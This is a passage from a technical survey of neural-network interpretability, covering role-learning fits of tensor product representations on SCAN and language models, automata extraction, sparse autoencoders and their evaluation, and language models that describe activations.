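The networks encoded the positions that their tasks required. On sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, the bag of words did about as well as any other scheme. Every scheme can reproduce a bag of words by giving all its roles the same vector, which explains why all the schemes scored so similarly on this task.

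For the same reason, a high score doesn't identify the scheme the network uses. Roles based on position from both ends can be equivalent to left-to-right roles if, for example, "fourth and last" and "fourth and second-to-last" get the same vector. The copying network's score of 0.99 with two-directional roles therefore doesn't show that it counts equally from both ends. Its score of 0.87 with left-to-right roles alone suggests that it mostly counts from the left.

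### Learning the roles

Hand-written schemes have the same weakness as a probe's labels, because the right one may not be on the list. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, replaced the list with a method called ROLE, which learns the scheme during the fit:

1. Choose a maximum number of roles, such as 50, and give each an adjustable vector.
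2. Have a second recurrent network read the input and give each word a set of weights over the roles, which add up to one.
3. Use the weighted average of the role vectors as the word's role.
4. Combine words and roles with the formula, and compare the result with the activation of the network under study, which stays frozen.
5. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, the linear map and the second network together to reduce the squared error.

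A word could still have a blend of all 50 roles, so Soulos and colleagues added penalties to discourage this. One penalty is the sum of a(1 − a) over a word's role weights a. It is 0 when a single role has all the weight and 0.5 when two roles have half each. Another penalty subtracts the sum of a², but since the weights add up to one, it differs from the first only by a constant.

The remaining penalty discourages two words from sharing a role. For each role, it adds [s(1 − s)]², where s is the role's total weight over the sequence. This term is 0 if no word or exactly one word has the role, and 4 if two words have it in full.

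### The SCAN commands

They tried ROLE on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into actions. "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump, and "jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times over. A recurrent network with an activation of 100 numbers translated 98.5% of the test commands correctly. The table gives the substitution accuracy for its activations:

| Role scheme | Accuracy (%) |
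|---|---|
| Learned, with blended roles | 94.8 |
| Learned, each word's top role only | 81.7 |
| Learned, top role only, formula fitted again | 92.4 |
| Neighbours | 44.0 |
| Both directions | 10.7 |
| Right-to-left | 7.0 |
| Left-to-right | 6.7 |
| Bag of words | 4.5 |
| Tree | 4.3 |

The 92.4% result is the best evidence for discrete roles. The network that assigns roles reads the whole command, so a finely tuned blend of roles could carry information about the other words, and the formula would then fit without any real division into roles. Restricting each word to one role mostly prevents this.

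ROLE returns numbered roles without names, so Soulos and colleagues had to interpret them by hand. ROLE used only 16 of the 50 roles. They wrote 47 rules for predicting the roles, and the rules matched ROLE's assignments exactly for 98.7% of the commands. Role 30 occurs only with the word "and". Role 17 occurs only in commands with "after", usually on that word, so the decoder could use it to determine that the second half must come first in the output. Role 8 goes to the last word before "after", and role 46 to the last word of the whole command. Tracking these positions is useful because "twice" and "thrice" can appear only at the end of a half.

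The complete scheme is much less tidy. In a single command without "twice" or "thrice", for example, role 46 goes to the action word. Soulos and colleagues think this untidiness shows the method's value, since nobody would have thought of this scheme. They also suggest that the untidiness may explain why such networks do badly on commands unlike their training data, though they did not test this.

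### Swapping parts of the encoding

The formula predicts how to edit an activation. In the earlier example, subtracting the matrix for 5 in first place from the matrix for "5, 7" and adding the matrix for 7 in first place gives [3 3; 1 1], the matrix for "7, 7". Soulos and colleagues made the same kind of edit to the SCAN encoder's real activations. They subtracted the part for "opposite" from the activation for "jump opposite left", added the part for "around", and checked whether the decoder now produced the actions for "jump around left".

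They also made several edits in a row to "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", replacing "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk", "left" with "right", "twice" with "thrice", and "opposite" with "around". The decoder's output was correct after every step. Accuracy stayed high over many commands, which is evidence that the decoder uses these parts, not just that the formula can reproduce the activations. They didn't replace "and" or "after" because changing either reassigns many of the other roles.

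### Natural sentences

Results on ordinary English were weaker. Soulos and colleagues fitted ROLE to four older sentence encoders, including InferSent. Two of the others, the Stanford sentiment model (SST) and SPINN, build up a sentence along a parse tree. The table expresses each squared error as a percentage of the bag of words' error for the same encoder, so lower is better:

| Encoder | ROLE, blended | ROLE, discrete | Tree roles |
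|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 93 | 133 | 179 |
| Skip-thought | 105 | 111 | 109 |
| SST | 59 | 69 | 64 |
| SPINN | 79 | 84 | 101 |

Soulos and colleagues concluded that this gave no evidence of compositional structure. That seems right for InferSent and Skip-thought but strict for the two tree-based encoders, where the learned roles removed 41% and 21% of the error. The scores above 100 also need careful interpretation. Tree roles can imitate a bag of words, so InferSent's 179 reflects a problem with the fitting or overfitting and is not evidence against trees.

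McCoy and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2018. They proposed that training did little to make these encoders store word order, because a model can do well on the training tasks without that information.

### Large language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, returned to hand-written roles and applied them to seven language models. A language model has no single activation for a whole sentence, so they used the activation at the full stop. They first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that activation. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, both with the model's own activation and with the one the formula computed using the roles subject, verb and object.

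With more varied sentences, roles based on counting words from both ends fitted much better than roles based on grammatical position, so the full stop seems to store mainly word order, not syntax. The number of roles didn't determine how well a scheme fitted. For lists of words, a scheme with 301 roles, one for each possible preceding word, did clearly worse than one with 12 positions.

The decoder often reconstructed the varied sentences better from the formula's results than from the model's activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure with some noise, which the formula removes. But the formula computes its result from the words and roles that the researchers supply, so it can restore words that the activation has lost. The result fits their explanation, but it also shows that substitution accuracy can overstate how much information a network has.

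The formula also leaves much of the variance in these activations unexplained. *A Unifying Perspective* fitted it to activations at the full stops of simple sentences in three language models and reports an explained variance above 0.60 for each, compared with 0.94 for small networks trained on digits. The rest could be noise or another kind of information that the decoder did not need.

A separately trained decoder can't show that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS-20b's activations for the changing part of the input, at every layer, with the formula's results. They report that the model's behaviour on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks changed little. When they also moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

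### What the formula assumes

ROLE removes the need to guess the roles, but three assumptions remain. Each has a warning sign:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher knows the fillers | "In-" usually means "not", but "inflammable" means the same as "flammable", so the two parts don't act as separate items | Errors concentrate on particular expressions |
| Roles are discrete | The network represents a role as a matter of degree | Blended roles fit much better than discrete ones |
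| Filled roles combine by addition | One word changes how the network stores another | The same swap changes the activation differently in different sentences |

On SCAN, the gap between blended and discrete roles was only 2.4 points, so the second assumption held well. The third assumption is harder to check with ROLE because the role it learns for a word can depend on the rest of the sentence. If one word affects another, that effect can appear as a change of role, and the formula still fits.

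You can't tell from a poor fit alone which assumption failed. In the 2018 experiments, one network read and wrote its digits in both directions, and none of the six schemes fitted it. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the network might use a scheme they hadn't tried, store structure without tensor products, or have no consistent method. It copied only 83% of sequences correctly, which makes the last possibility plausible.

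### Finite-state machines and codebooks

Other methods learn a finite-state machine, which reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in one of the states designated as accepting. For example, a machine with two states can accept exactly the strings that have an even number of a's. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts such machines from recurrent networks that classify strings.

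Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that learns a machine by asking a teacher two types of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which they answer by having the network classify the string. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct for all strings. They can't answer this directly with the network, so they divide its activations into a finite number of regions and compare the result with the proposed machine. When the two disagree on a string, the researchers run that string through the network. If the machine was wrong, L* corrects it, and if the division was too coarse, the researchers refine it.

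This method needs no list of roles, but it assumes that a finite number of states can describe what the network does. A correct finite-state machine also describes mainly which strings the network accepts. The early experiments with Elman's networks showed that a network can accept exactly the right strings without arranging its activations by state.

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tried to read discrete symbols directly from a frozen video model, V-JEPA 2. Liu trained a codebook of eight vectors on activations from 48 short videos and replaced each activation with the number of the nearest vector. The distribution of numbers differed significantly between pairs of activities, such as archery and bowling. But the number carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about which of the two activities a video showed, out of a possible one bit. The activities also differed in setting,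 as well as in the movements Liu wanted to compare. Archery was outdoors and bowling indoors.

A codebook turns any activations into discrete symbols, even activations that vary smoothly, so getting symbols out is not evidence that the model had them. Liu's results suggest that the model didn't have them, at least for these activities, which shared most of their symbols and differed only in how often each symbol occurred.

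### Do networks contain symbols?

In *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, McCoy (2025) claims that deep learning systems "already have implicit symbolic structure" and cites the tensor product fits as evidence. This claim is about how the finished activations are organised. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network computes tensor products, and they compare their work to describing a feather without explaining how it grows.

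*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks approximate symbolic systems. It distinguishes the problem a system solves from the process it uses to solve it. Networks learn from text that follows the symbolic rules of grammar, logic and code, so symbols describe the problem well. The process may be quite different and still give nearly the same answers. The paper, which McCoy and Pavlick co-wrote, leaves open the possibility that networks do implement symbols.

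Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known sceptics, argued in 1988 that the neural networks of the time could not explain human thought. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this because it builds both sentences from the same parts, but a network might learn one without the other. Griffiths and colleagues think that large language models have weakened this argument, since these models combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training. But they acknowledge that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can still alter a model's behaviour in ways that a symbolic system would avoid.

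One test by McCoy and colleagues bears on the sceptics' argument. They fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. The language model therefore stores subjects in a consistent way, whichever word fills the role. But the model's training data surely included many sentences about what scientists do, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a combination absent from that data.

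The fits don't settle whether networks have symbolic structure or only approximate it, because a good approximation would pass the same tests. The formula's failures would be more informative. On SCAN, the decoder was right 98.5% of the time with the real activations and 92.4% with discrete roles. If a better set of roles closed that gap, that would support McCoy's position. If the missing information turned out to be graded, or specific to particular phrases, "approximate" would be more accurate. But researchers would first have to agree on how close a network must come to count as having symbols, which is similar to Pavlick's point about meaning.

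## Splitting activations into a dictionary of features

ROLE can learn which roles a network gives to the parts of its input, but the researcher has to specify the parts. A sparse autoencoder needs only the activations, from which it learns a long list of directions called a dictionary. It relies on the assumption that each activation is roughly the sum of a few of these directions.

### More features than neurons

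Researchers call each number in an activation a neuron. A neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so neurons are poor units to study, even though they are the obvious choice. The standard explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. With more directions than neurons, the directions would not all be at right angles to each other.

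Suppose that a network has two neurons and represents three topics:

| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Jazz | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with every topic, so it can't be labeled with just one, but the two neurons together still identify the topic. The dot product of the tax activation with the tax direction is 1, and with each of the other two directions it is −0.5, so setting negative results to zero leaves only tax. But if a text covers all three topics, the directions add up to (0, 0), which is also the activation for a text about none of them. This arrangement therefore works only if most features are absent from most inputs.

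### How a sparse autoencoder works

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe a common version of the method, which handles each activation h in four steps:

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant.
2. The sparsity rule keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones. The result is a list z with one strength per entry, nearly all of them zero.
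3. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction ĥ.
4. The loss is the squared distance between ĥ and h. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants to reduce it.

If we use the three topic directions for both the dictionary and the encoder and leave out the constants, the activation (−1, 1.73) gets scores of −1 for cats, 2 for tax and −1 for jazz. With K = 1, only the tax score remains, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original activation up to rounding.

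Real dictionaries are far larger. The main experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used activations of 2,304 numbers and a dictionary of 73,728 entries, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

Architectures differ mainly in the second step. The older ReLU version adds λ times the sum of the strengths to the loss instead of fixing K, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch, so some activations can use more entries than others. Matryoshka autoencoders train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

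### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers usually give a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak or absent, and ask what the first group has in common. One feature learned from news headlines was active on "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest" and on a headline about Baltimore clergy marching peacefully during riots. It was named "Protests or actions of dissent". Another feature, learned from general text, was active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

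A second step checks the name. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a short description. A separate copy of the model then received the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and had to identify which ones did. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

This score can be high for a name that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about hash browns, and its name is "food". The name fits all the activating texts. If only 5% of the random comparison texts mention food, the name doesn't fit the other 95%, so the score is 0.975. Comparison texts about other foods would show that the name is too broad.

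### What sparsity assumes

Imagine that a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a red square gives (1, 1). If the dictionary has room for a third entry of length one, (0.71, 0.71), there are two exact reconstructions:

| Reconstruction of (1, 1) | Active entries | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Separate "red" and "square" features reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly, and so does a single "red square" feature. Only the sparsity penalty distinguishes the two options, and it is lower for the single feature, even if every later layer uses red and square separately. The activation alone cannot correct this, because it is (1, 1) whether later layers use red and square separately or together.

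If K is fixed at 2 instead, both reconstructions are allowed and have the same loss, so training doesn't favor the combined feature. If K is fixed at 1, only the reconstruction with the combined feature is allowed. Choosing K (or λ) therefore amounts to a structural hypothesis about how many features the network combines at once, and a researcher without labels has little basis for that choice.

The method also assumes that features are straight directions. A dictionary can describe the circle of weekdays only by covering it with several entries.

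### Acting on known concepts

Published results on sparse autoencoders seem to conflict. Peng, Movva and colleagues think this is because some tasks, such as detecting flattery in a text or making a model less flattering, take a concept as input, while others, such as finding out what predicts how many people click on a headline, produce concepts as output. They accept that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simpler tools on the first kind of task, but argue that these networks are especially useful for the second.

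A concept is unknown in this sense if the researcher can't say in advance that it is the answer to their question. For example, a researcher may be familiar with surprise but not know that it predicts clicks. This is a weaker requirement than having no word for the concept.

Two large comparisons provide the evidence on known concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on a front page and whether one statement follows from another. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder computed from those activations. They also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, conditions in which one might expect a short list of meaningful features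 to help. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, the classifier based on the autoencoder did not outperform the ordinary one in any of these settings.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. To test steering, they had the model answer a request such as "where should I visit today?" fluently and relevantly while including a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer 0 if the concept was missing, 1 if it was included minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if it fitted naturally. Prompting the model to mention the concept and fine-tuning it on examples both worked better than strengthening the autoencoder's matching feature.

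Peng, Movva and colleagues explain that an autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some of what it has. They add that language models are trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage.

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result and claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9b-it and concepts from several Stack Exchange forums.

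### Discovering unknown concepts

The main positive example is a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025 for finding concepts that predict an outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out its three steps:

1. Run every text through a sparse autoencoder, which gives one strength per feature.
2. Use a statistical model to select the features that best predict the outcome. One option is LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.
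3. Have a language model name each selected feature, and treat the name as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protest get more clicks".

Movva and colleagues applied the method to outcomes including clicks on headlines and the party of speakers in Congress. They compared it with topic models, counts of short word sequences, selecting features directly from the text's activations, and asking a language model for hypotheses. Peng, Movva and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these alternatives and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

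Other researchers have used the same approach to compare language models. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that Grok-4 asks users for more context more often than GPT-5 does, a difference of 45.6 points. Another group found that the larger of two OLMo2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". A researcher listing differences to test would probably not have included archaic spelling. The approach has also been applied to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and it showed that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

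Peng, Movva and colleagues add that faulty features can be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without using the feature again. A feature can suggest the right hypothesis even if it misses half of all protest headlines. Testing with direct labels removes false leads, but it can't reveal a concept missing from the dictionary.

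A large dictionary also makes false positives likely. If none of 73,728 features were related to clicks, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 3,700 of them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining this kind of search with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

The argument has a bigger gap for the study of representations. Labelling the headlines and counting clicks can confirm that protest attracts readers, and this direct check works because it doesn't involve the network. For the same reason, it provides no evidence that protest is a unit in the network.

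Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provide better evidence of that kind, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. They gave a language model the first line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, a feature for words rhyming with "it" and a feature for "rabbit" were already active. This suggested that the model chooses its rhyme in advance, and interventions on the features confirmed it. Researchers could have found this with a probe, but only if they had thought to look there for the last word of the second line. The feature also had to be specific to "rabbit", because a feature for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

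### Recovering planted features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from a known list. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to make each activation. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. They gave each one the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, neither of which users know in practice.

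They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

In one setting, all features were equally common. In the other, some were much rarer than others, to reflect real language models. The most common feature could appear in about 6% of the activations, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

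| Feature frequencies | Architecture | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
| Equal | JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none |
| Equal | TopK | not compared here | 99.9% |
| Unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |
| Unequal | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |

TopK found the features almost perfectly, so the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find them. The other architectures reconstructed the activations fairly well using the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

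When features occurred with unequal frequencies, almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the features, so explained variance is a poor measure of how completely it has recovered them.

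This weakens the case for discovery more than the 113 tasks did, because an unknown concept worth finding may well be rare. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, though, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder, and TopK again performed best when they used a published artificial dataset with correlated features.

### Partly random dictionaries

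They also trained three baselines on real activations, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, to test how well a dictionary scores when part of it can't learn freely. The first froze the dictionary's directions at random values, the second froze the encoder's directions, and the third let each dictionary direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point was at least 0.8.

On the naming test, their headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The table gives three other scores for the BatchTopK architecture with about 160 active features:

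| Version | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the feature that best separates a concept's positive and negative examples. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. For example, a swap might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language spoken there as French.

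The best baseline on each score came close to the trained version, but no single baseline came close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. Every baseline could also train its remaining parts, so training could still determine when a feature with a random direction was active.

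The results show that a fitting name is weak evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units, but they don't show that trained features are random. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a human concept by chance, and sparse autoencoders find features even in networks with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

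### Different runs, different features

A simple way to check a dictionary is to train it again from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose did this in 2025 and found that two dictionaries trained on the same data can contain substantially different features. A feature that appears in only one of them may be a product of the training procedure.

An October 2026 paper, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blames the encoder. It has to guess the strengths in a single pass, and the dictionary then learns from these guesses. To measure the loss, they made artificial activations, trained autoencoders on them, and then searched for the best strengths for each activation while keeping the learned dictionary fixed. For a ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 entries, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For one with 12,288 entries, whose directions were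 mostly wrong, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. Better strengths can't rescue a bad dictionary after training, so they moved the search into the training itself:

1. With the dictionary held fixed, find the strengths for each activation that give the lowest squared error plus sparsity penalty.
2. Keep the entries that this selects, and recalculate their strengths without the penalty.
3. With the strengths held fixed, adjust the dictionary to reduce the error, and penalise entries that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

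The second step corrects the bias caused by the penalty, which makes strengths too low. Suppose an activation is twice a dictionary entry of length one. The best strength a minimises ½(2 − a)² + λa, which gives a = 2 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the strength is 1.5, which is 25% too low. Without the penalty, it is 2.

On 16 kinds of artificial data, the method recovered the true features almost perfectly, including cases with large dictionaries and very unequal frequencies in which ordinary autoencoders failed. For real activations, Choi and colleagues trained each method three times on two vision models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They matched the entries of different runs one to one and measured how similar the matched entries were:

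| Measure of agreement between runs | New method | Gain over the average of six autoencoders | Gain over the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of directions | 0.84 | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Correlation of strengths | 0.78 | 35.9% | 13.3% |

The new method's directions are only slightly better than those of the best existing autoencoder, but its strengths are much more consistent. The method takes more computation, and nobody has yet shown that its advantage holds for models with billions of parameters.

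Agreement between runs also doesn't show that their results are right. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not the network uses them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that in their artificial data, agreement correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. That data consisted entirely of sparse sums of fixed directions, so the correlation may not hold for real activations built in another way.

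### Does dictionary size change the units?

Researchers have repeatedly found that a broad feature in a small dictionary splits into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. If this continued indefinitely, the features would depend on the dictionary size that the researcher picks. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that the splitting eventually stops because networks have a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms.

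Their example is a network with one direction for "pet", one for "cat" and one for "dog", where the "pet" feature is active whenever either of the others is. What an autoencoder learns depends on how many entries it can spend on pets:

| Entries available | What they represent | Active on all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Mostly pet, with a little cat and dog | Yes |
| Two | Pet plus cat; pet plus dog | No single entry is |
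| Three | Pet; cat; dog | Yes, the first |

With two dictionary entries, the "pet" feature seems to have split. With three, the "pet" feature returns if the sparsity rule allows two entries to be active per animal. If the rule allows only one, the combined entries remain the better solution, as with "red square".

They prove that, under certain conditions, a larger dictionary recovers more of the atoms, starting with the most common. To test the theory, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn each text into a single activation, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. 26% to 59% of the directions matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

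They also found a feature that disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the broad feature for words starting with "a" was active on words with four particular beginnings:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most cases. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest one, the dip disappeared. Much of the apparent effect of dictionary size may therefore come from an overly strict sparsity limit.

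Small dictionaries can also merge features. One entry in a dictionary of 4,096 entries responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate entries for these, and the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?" activated the entry for the films but not the one for electrical devices.

This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because Peng, Kleinberg and Garg counted two directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of 45 degrees. Choi and colleagues' small dictionary for a vision model had a golden retriever feature, while their larger one had six related features, such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, with similarities to the original of 0.65 to 0.75. A threshold of 0.7 could count the retriever feature as matched even though it was no longer a single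 feature. The results across text collections (25% to 57%) barely changed under a stricter rule that counts a match only if neither direction has another possible partner, so such cases can't explain most of the overlap there.

The proof that the atoms are unique also avoids the problem of (1, 1) by assumption. It requires that features vary separately in strength, and it excludes dictionaries in which one entry is the sum of two others that could be active with it. Under those conditions, "red square" can't be an alternative to "red" and "square". The proof doesn't show whether a real network meets these conditions, which is what a researcher would want to know. The experiments also covered only models that produce one activation per text, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest the internal layers of language models as a natural next test.

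### Which scores can identify a better dictionary?

Developers usually justify a new kind of sparse autoencoder by its scores on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether these scores stay the same when the tests are repeated, improve during training and match the ground truth on artificial data.

Two tests failed several of these checks. In one, researchers train a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which all doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears after they remove the features linked to gender. The other checks whether removing the features linked to one profession damages the probe for that profession more than the probes for others. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoder was trained, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than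 a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test.

The remaining tests are poor at detecting small differences between autoencoders. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each, and only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance would produce. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which stayed high in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment even though most of the true features were not recovered. On several other scores, a different design ranked first in each of the three training runs.

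Chanin also estimated how much two single scores must differ for the difference to be meaningful, using an autoencoder for the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues had studied. The threshold for automatic naming is 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small. The threshold for probing with one feature is 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72.

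The most reliable test Chanin found for features uses the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Its results are consistent because it covers many tasks and fits its probes carefully, but all the tasks use human labels. The best available score for a tool meant to discover unknown concepts therefore measures how well it isolates concepts people have already labeled.

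## Having a language model describe the activations

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered features, which someone still has to name. Other methods give the activation to a language model, which describes it in ordinary sentences. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers before the first layer, so researchers can write a prompt with a placeholder token and replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation they want to understand. The model that writes the description is called the verbalizer, and the model that produced the activation is called the target. The two usually start as copies of the same network.

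### Training on questions with known answers

Ordinary language models can describe activations to some extent, but they do much better when trained to do so. Pan and colleagues built a training set called LatentQA from conversations in which an instruction determines what information the activations should contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks the target to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. It learns to answer that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

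Karvonen and colleagues call a model trained this way an activation oracle. They found that oracles give better answers if they are first trained on a more general task, reconstructing the text that an activation came from.

Researchers can write such training examples only when they already know what the activations contain. For an unfamiliar representation, they have to hope that the oracle is still accurate, and they have no correct answers to check its descriptions against. The oracle may also guess its answer from the question, for example by saying "yes" when a researcher asks whether the target represents the user as Russian.

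Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw both problems in oracles they trained. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When they asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained the oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made this worse.

### Would the text alone have been enough?

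A correct answer doesn't show that the verbalizer learned anything about the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions that earlier studies had used, such as which currency a country has. They gave the target a text that mentioned the country, and the verbalizer had to name the currency from the activations. For comparison, they gave the same model the text itself and no activations:

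| Method | Input | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | Activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, which needs no training | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary prompting | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

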